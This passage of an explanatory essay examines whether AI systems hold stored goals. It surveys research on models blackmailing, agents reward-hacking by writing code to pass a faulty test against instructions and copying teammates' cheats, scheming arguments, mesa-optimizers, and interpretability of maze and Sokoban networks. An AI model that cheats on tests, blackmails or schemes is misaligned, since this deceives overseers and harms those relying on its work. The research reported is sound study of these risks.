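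The shared variable need not be a goal. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model whose safety training doesn't cover a situation falls back on what its original training text suggests an AI would do, which in a dramatic story is often something sinister. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result is equally consistent with a change in the character the model portrays and a change in what the model wants. The researchers say they don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on small and mid-sized models.

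Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical training on examples of good behaviour can still end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. The examples fitted more than one value, just as the 600 open grids fitted more than one rule, so an observer who knew only the examples could not have predicted which value each model would apply to new cases.

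Successes like these are apparently not the norm. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement from a team with access to the models, not the result of one experiment. It suggests that a character trait seen in one setting should be taken to describe the model's behaviour only in that setting until someone tests it elsewhere.

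### A teammate's cheat

Context can also change behaviour without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass a test and asked them to report any task they could not complete as specified. When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

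An observer who had watched these agents working alone would naturally attribute to them the goal "solve the problem within the rules", which predicts about 7% cheating in teams too. The goal "make the tests pass by any means" does no better, because it predicts that most agents would have cheated when alone. A cue-based rule such as "when a cheat is in view, cheat" predicts the outcome, but an observer who had never seen an agent with a shared record would have had no reason to list it.

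One can make the goal fit the results afterwards by adding a belief. Perhaps the agents want their work accepted and take an accepted cheat as a sign that cheating is allowed. Vaid found support for this. Among agents with no cheat in view, adding one sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted raised cheating from 4 in 68 to 30 in 68. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying of the cheat from 96% to 68%. Agents that cheated wrote their own code instead of copying the teammate's, so they were not just repeating text.

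Other results don't fit the repaired goal. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat and the record showed this, 34% of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. In another experiment, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. If acceptance were the agents' only goal, who wrote the code should not affect whether they copy it. Vaid offers a second explanation, that the record supplies a working method, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats. Permission and method probably both matter, and an accurate description needs the goal, the belief and several cues.

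The change did not last long. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% for other agents), even though the record for that problem was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%. The model's parameters never changed, so the increase in cheating came from the text in its context. "This model is a cheat" would have predicted only the first result, while "this conversation has turned into one where cheating is acceptable" would have predicted both.

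Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so "it follows the stated rule" described it correctly whether or not it saw a teammate's cheat. This result may not extend to other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from a teammate's code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

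## Whether a goal inside the network is more than a summary

The description of the cheating agents included a goal, a belief and several cues, which an observer could only infer from the agents' behaviour. But a network might also store a goal and use it to compute its actions. Suppose one part of the grid agent's network stores the target's colour, and the rest works out the shortest route to any square of that colour. Changing that part from yellow to blue would then send the agent to blue squares without more training. If the network instead stores a separate response for each of the 600 arrangements, no single change would do this. Both networks make the same moves, so "it wants the yellow square" describes them equally well, but only the first has a part that corresponds to the goal.

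### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) describes a machine that would behave intelligently with nothing intelligent inside it. Its programmers consider every string of sentences that somebody could type in an hour, which is a finite number because English has finitely many words. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always answers sensibly. When a person types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person types C, the machine does the same with the strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on.

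Block's machine can reply sensibly to anything, yet he thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows is its programmers'. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. Block concludes that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation while only one was intelligent, because they process information differently. He calls this view psychologism. It doesn't require intelligent beings to work the way people do, but it excludes some ways of producing behaviour, such as looking up every answer.

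The same argument applies to goals. A table of the grid agent's moves for every arrangement of walls has about 5 billion entries of 2 bits each, or about 1.3 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Once somebody had filled in the table using a route-finding program, the phone could steer the agent around any wall by a shortest route. The goal would describe this agent perfectly, although nothing on the phone finds routes. A six-by-six grid would distinguish the table from a stored planner, because the table has no entries for that grid and the planner might still find routes.

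Block's conversation machine is far beyond anything people could build. Someone who types 40 words a minute types 2,400 in an hour. Even if only two words made sense at each point, there would be 2²⁴⁰⁰ strings, or about 10⁷²², while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

AI alignment researchers disagree about how much the example of a giant lookup table matters. Some hold that two systems with the same behaviour are equally goal-directed by definition, and that looking inside them only makes it easier to predict what they will do in new situations. A critic of this view replied that nobody could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically but work in fundamentally different ways. The critic compared arguments from giant tables to telling a rocket engineer that "length" is a poor concept because it behaves oddly near the speed of light. The critic also argued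 that internal structure matters a great deal in practice. For example, it would be hard to tell the full AlphaGo program from one of its networks playing without search by their moves alone, but knowing which one is playing helps to predict its move in a new position.

Both sides wanted to predict behaviour, and they differed mainly over how much anyone can learn from behaviour without assumptions about what produces it. Block's argument shows that a goal can fit a system's behaviour perfectly without being stored in the system. But a trained network that handles far more situations than it has room to list must compute its responses, and it is an open question whether it computes them from a goal or from rules.

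### The cost of a separate goal

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce networks with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. They criticised this idea because it supports an argument that AI systems will scheme. According to that argument, far more goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would not, so if training more or less picks a goal and the behaviour follows, it seems likely to pick a goal that leads to scheming. Counting goals in this way makes little sense if training shapes the behaviour first and the goal only summarises it.

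Their first reason is efficiency. Developers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separately trained parts. A network that could pursue any goal would also have to learn things that are useless for its present goal, and could not take shortcuts that work only for that goal. For example, a grid agent that only ever needs yellow squares can ignore every other colour.

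Wentworth replied that training a network as a whole doesn't mean the result has no separate parts. Evolution shaped organisms as wholes too, and they turned out very modular. Belrose answered that the concept of modularity was too vague to be useful. Wentworth agreed that nobody has a good definition yet, but thought the same had once been true of the concepts in every science.

A commenter on the essay raised a different objection, that a system can pursue one goal without being ready to pursue every other goal. For example, a chess robot with a camera can discard what it sees of the board's wood grain. This seems right, and it removes much of the supposed disadvantage of storing a goal. However, it also makes a stored goal less like a slot whose contents can be swapped. If the robot's abilities are good only for chess, replacing "win" with another goal might not produce coherent behavior.

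Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope criticised, distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In the clean kind, the goal is separate from the system's knowledge and reasoning, so changing the goal redirects both. In the messy kind, behaviour that looks goal-directed comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires, with no clear line between goals, beliefs and abilities. He relates this distinction to how "sphex-ish" a system is, a term that comes from Sphex, a digger wasp known for repeating a fixed routine. A sphex-ish system seems to pursue a goal until a small change in its circumstances makes its heuristics misfire.

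Carlsmith suspects that people are somewhere between reasoning explicitly about goals and relying on heuristics. They can often work out how to do a task they have never tried, which requires reasoning that can serve almost any purpose. But a person may have no desire for cookies until they walk past the jar. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, although the same instincts would lead to bad trades in cryptocurrencies. Varied tasks therefore favour explicit reasoning about goals, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of tasks favours heuristics.

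Messiness can also affect how well an agent pursues a goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable men who apply for a job on a factory farm. Fred doesn't care about animals and loves the work. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob would probably do the job worse, because his compassion would make him gentler and more easily distracted. If his goals and his abilities were cleanly separate, he would work as well as Fred.

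Carlsmith thinks scheming may require cleaner goal-directedness than ordinary good behaviour does, because a schemer must be ready to drop its good habits once they stop serving its real aim. But he does not conclude that messy systems are safe, since people are messy and still seek power. He accepts the plausible part of the cost argument, which is that training may not fully separate goals from everything else. Even if that is true, a network could still have stored goals.

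### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that an observer might learn little about what a system does from its stored objective. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation. A classifier trained on past cases estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system has an explicit objective and searches for the plan that best meets it, but "it wants to avoid lawsuits" may describe it badly because its choice also depends on which plans the language model tends to propose.

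If N is 1, the system uses its only plan, and the objective makes no difference. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is an absurd plan that the classifier wrongly scores as the safest, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. With 10 proposals, the chance of getting at least one such plan is about 0.1%. With 10,000 it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost certain. Searching through more proposals therefore makes the system more likely to choose a plan that the classifier has misjudged. Belrose and Pope argue that more searching would not lead the system to blackmail the administrator into cancelling all surgery, since nothing in the records of past operations would make a classifier give that plan an extreme score.

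Wentworth mostly accepted this point. An internal symbol for a goal need not correspond neatly to anything in the world, but Wentworth expects evolution and training to push such symbols towards roughly matching real categories. The hospital example leaves out that pressure, because the classifier learned from old records and nobody trained the system as a whole. If somebody had, endless cleaning would have earned a low reward whenever it came up, and training would have corrected the classifier, except for its mistakes about situations that never came up.

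The example is a good reason not to name an inner objective after what its designers intended, but it doesn't show that the objective is irrelevant to prediction. Someone who knew that the system picks whichever plan the classifier scores lowest, and could inspect the classifier, might foresee the endless cleaning, while someone who had only watched the system choose sensible plans from ten proposals probably would not.

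### Whether goals explain anything

Goal reductionism treats goals as derived from behaviour, and Carlsmith objected that this doesn't fit human action. If he buys a flight because he wants to go to New York, his representation of that goal and of how the flight would achieve it helps to explain the purchase. If the airline then cancelled the flight, the same representation of the goal could lead him to buy a train ticket.

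Belrose and Pope argue that an agent's goal cannot change unless its behaviour would also change in at least one possible situation. A change of goal that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. They take this as a sign that behaviour is more basic than goals. Wentworth, who had pointed out that one could just as well reduce goals to internal mechanisms, called the argument decent but was not persuaded.

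A stored goal could explain a system's behaviour, rather than only summarise it, even if every difference between two goals showed up in behaviour somewhere. For example, changing the setting on a working thermostat always changes what it does at some temperature, so its behaviour at all temperatures reveals the setting. Yet the setting explains when the heating comes on, and not the other way round, because turning the dial changes what the thermostat does, while lighting a fire can make it switch the heating off without moving the dial.

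The commenter with the chess robot also compared goals to nuclear explosions. There is no minimum number of atomic nuclei that must split to make an explosion, and at the lowest level there are only fast neutrons and splitting atoms. It would still be odd to conclude that the explosion is only an interpretation people choose. In the same way, a goal could consist entirely of heuristics and still be real. The commenter added that anyone who reduces goals to heuristics should explain why those heuristics fit together so well that they look like a goal.

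That reply works against the claim that only fundamental things are real, but not against everything else Belrose and Pope believe. Belrose said in the discussion that they had not meant to deny that goals will describe some AI systems well. The remaining dispute is whether particular networks contain something like the thermostat's setting, which researchers can investigate by experiment.

### Search as a compressed policy

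*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives a reason to expect that trained systems will have internal objectives. It introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained system that itself searches for whatever scores well on some internal objective. Training tends to favour simpler policies, and a policy that encodes how to search for good actions can be much simpler than one that encodes every detail of what to do.

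The table for all arrangements of walls in the grid takes about 10 billion bits. A route-finding program would be a million times shorter even if it took 10,000 bits. On the open grid, however, the four rules are shorter than the goal with its planner, so a preference for short policies favours the rules. The case for search therefore depends on training that is varied enough for simple rules to fail.

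*Risks from Learned Optimization* also treats the choice as a way of dividing up a fixed amount of optimisation, P. Producing a system that does an amount x of its own searching in each environment uses up f(x), and the remaining P − f(x) goes into tuning the policy directly. Suppose the tuning has to be spread evenly over N different environments, while the search helps in full in each of them. Each environment then benefits by

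(P − f(x)) / N + x.

For example, if P is 100 and f(x) is x², the best x is N/2, up to a limit of 10. With one environment, x is 0.5 and almost everything goes into tuning. With ten, x is 5. With twenty or more, x reaches its limit of 10 and everything goes into search.

Wentworth believes compression gives a sound argument for expecting goal slots, for the same reasons that networks learn general patterns instead of memorising their training data. Belrose called this argument confused. Belrose asked for a rigorous definition of search and a reason to think search is compressive in the sense that matters for neural networks, and expects networks either to be biased away from search or to learn only harmless kinds of it.

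Wentworth admits that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to make the argument formal. His working definition of general-purpose search is the ability to take a description of a problem from some fairly broad class and solve it. People do this by breaking a large problem into smaller ones and solving those the same way, so Wentworth expects systems with this ability to contain an explicit search procedure. But he tentatively doubts that such search is compressive in current architectures, and expects most of the danger to come from different ones.

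The two largely agreed about the networks of 2024. One exception was that a language model can search outside its network by writing out its reasoning. Wentworth noted that this didn't work very well at the time. Language model agents have since become far more capable, so this kind of search matters more than it seemed to then.

### Moving the cheese inside a network

Experiments on smaller networks can show what training has put inside them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the top-right corner.

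Mini and colleagues tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice 82.4% of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after accounting for the length of the route. An agent that weighed the effort of reaching the cheese would respond to the length of the route, not the distance through the walls. The agent's behavior looks more like a response triggered by seeing cheese nearby, which fits Belrose and Pope's description of contextually activated heuristics.

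The researchers then examined the activity about halfway through the network. It consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced the values in those 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was in a different place, the agent's most likely move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze where the cheese was in the same place.

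The researchers could also steer the agent by editing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the matching part of the maze. The agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to send to places far from its usual path to the top right. Editing all 11 channels worked only slightly better than editing one, and moving the real cheese worked better than either, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. Subtracting the activity associated with cheese made the agent seek it less, but adding more of that activity had no effect.

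Mini and colleagues describe the channels as representations of a goal. The channels are more than an observer's summary, because changing them changes what the agent does. But the edits changed the location the network represented for the cheese, not what the agent sought. A network that followed the rule "step towards the cheese" would also need to represent the cheese's location, and editing that representation would redirect the agent too. In the researchers' tests, subtracting the cheese activity was often equivalent to stopping the network from seeing the cheese. An edit that made the agent seek another object with the same skill, like the change from yellow to blue, would be much stronger evidence of a stored goal.

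### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. One kind of neural network plays it very well after ordinary reinforcement learning, although its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. It passes information through the same three layers three times before each move and carries the results over to the next move. It solves more puzzles if it has to wait a few steps before starting.

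Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a network plans. By their definition, an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They trained simple probes, like those used on the language model in the grid tests, on the network's activity at each square. The probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if ever, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. They did far better than probes given only the board.

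Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. When Bush and colleagues gave the network five extra steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate.

They then tested whether the routes affected what the agent did. They built levels with a short and a long way to the solution and added activity that represented the long way. When they made this edit in the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random edits of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. This is strong evidence that the network acts on its plan. The tests on the language model's activity did not provide such evidence.

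In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same kind. They found channels in which a high value at a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they wiped the memory of the 59 channels that hold such paths, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they wiped the other 37.

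Small sets of weights, the same at every square, extend each path by one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase the part that leads to a dead end. When a box has two competing paths, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

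This is roughly what the compression argument predicts, since a few weights, reused throughout, replace a vast number of separate responses. It also helps that the network can run the same layers repeatedly, which a search requires and many other architectures don't allow within a single pass.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found a mesa-optimizer. The network clearly plans, and its planning is hard to describe as just a collection of heuristics. Yet each step follows a very simple rule, such as "if a path reaches this square, extend it to the next", and these simple responses to local features add up to a planner. Carlsmith makes the general point that even the cleanest goal-directed computation consists of smaller computations that don't look goal-directed.

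The evidence for a stored goal is weaker. The channels hold a plan, which starts from the boxes and targets because the weights respond to those objects. The goal of getting boxes onto targets therefore seems to be built into how the network plans, with no separate part that someone could replace to give it a different goal.

The preference for short routes is a clearer case of a goal that only describes behaviour. The training reward fell by 0.1 for every step, and the agent generally takes the shorter of two paths. But the values in the path channels don't measure a path's length. The agent usually chooses the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. An observer would naturally say that the agent wants to finish quickly, but one who attributed this to a stored dislike of long routes would have missed that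 its choice could be changed this way.

These results come from a network whose layers match the layout of the board, in a game where planning is essential. Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### A world model in the agent's choices

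Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent of any design must have learned how its environment works if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's results from a given state never change. The agent receives a goal as an instruction, such as to reach one state and then another. The length of such a sequence is the goal's depth.

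In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a grid has a slippery square where a step to the right fails 30% of the time, and the observer wants to find this number from the agent's choices. The observer tells the agent either to go up first and then slip at most k times in 20 attempts, or to go down first and then slip more than k times. A capable agent chooses the first move that goes with the likelier result. When k is 5, the chance of more than five slips is about 58%, so the agent goes down. When k is 6, the chance of at most six slips is about 61%, so it goes up. The switch at 6 gives an estimate of 6/20, or 30%.

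In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. If the agent can handle all goals up to depth n, and its chance of success is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, then an observer can calculate P from its choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 30% and δ is 10%, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for goals of depth 100 and about 2 for goals of depth 1,000. If the agent can only pursue goals it must reach with its next action, its choices may reveal nothing about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

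The theorem is about knowledge of the environment and is not evidence for a stored goal. The agent receives its goal as an input, so the theorem assumes something like a goal slot. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and every history would also meet their conditions, and an observer could extract the same probabilities from it. The result therefore supports saying that a general agent's behaviour contains accurate beliefs about its world, but it does not answer Block's question about the mechanism.

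*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything. Agents that act partly at random must have a δ below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would achieve at least half of the best possible success without revealing anything. The paper also shows that agents that don't act at random need only handle goals with two alternatives.

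The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and set no time limit. After its first move, the agent can wander at random and still do as well as possible, so all of its knowledge shows in that move. It may reach its goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it would not need to know the underlying world.

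Like the agents in these theorems, language model agents usually receive their goals from outside, as written instructions. The sentence that tells an agent which square to reach is stored, the agent computes its moves from that sentence, and changing a few words redirects the agent. The sentence is closer to a goal slot than anything in the maze or Sokoban networks, although it is in the text and not in the network's weights. It also contains only what the user asked for. The language model's detours for useless keys did not serve the goal in its instructions, so at least some of its behavior had another cause.
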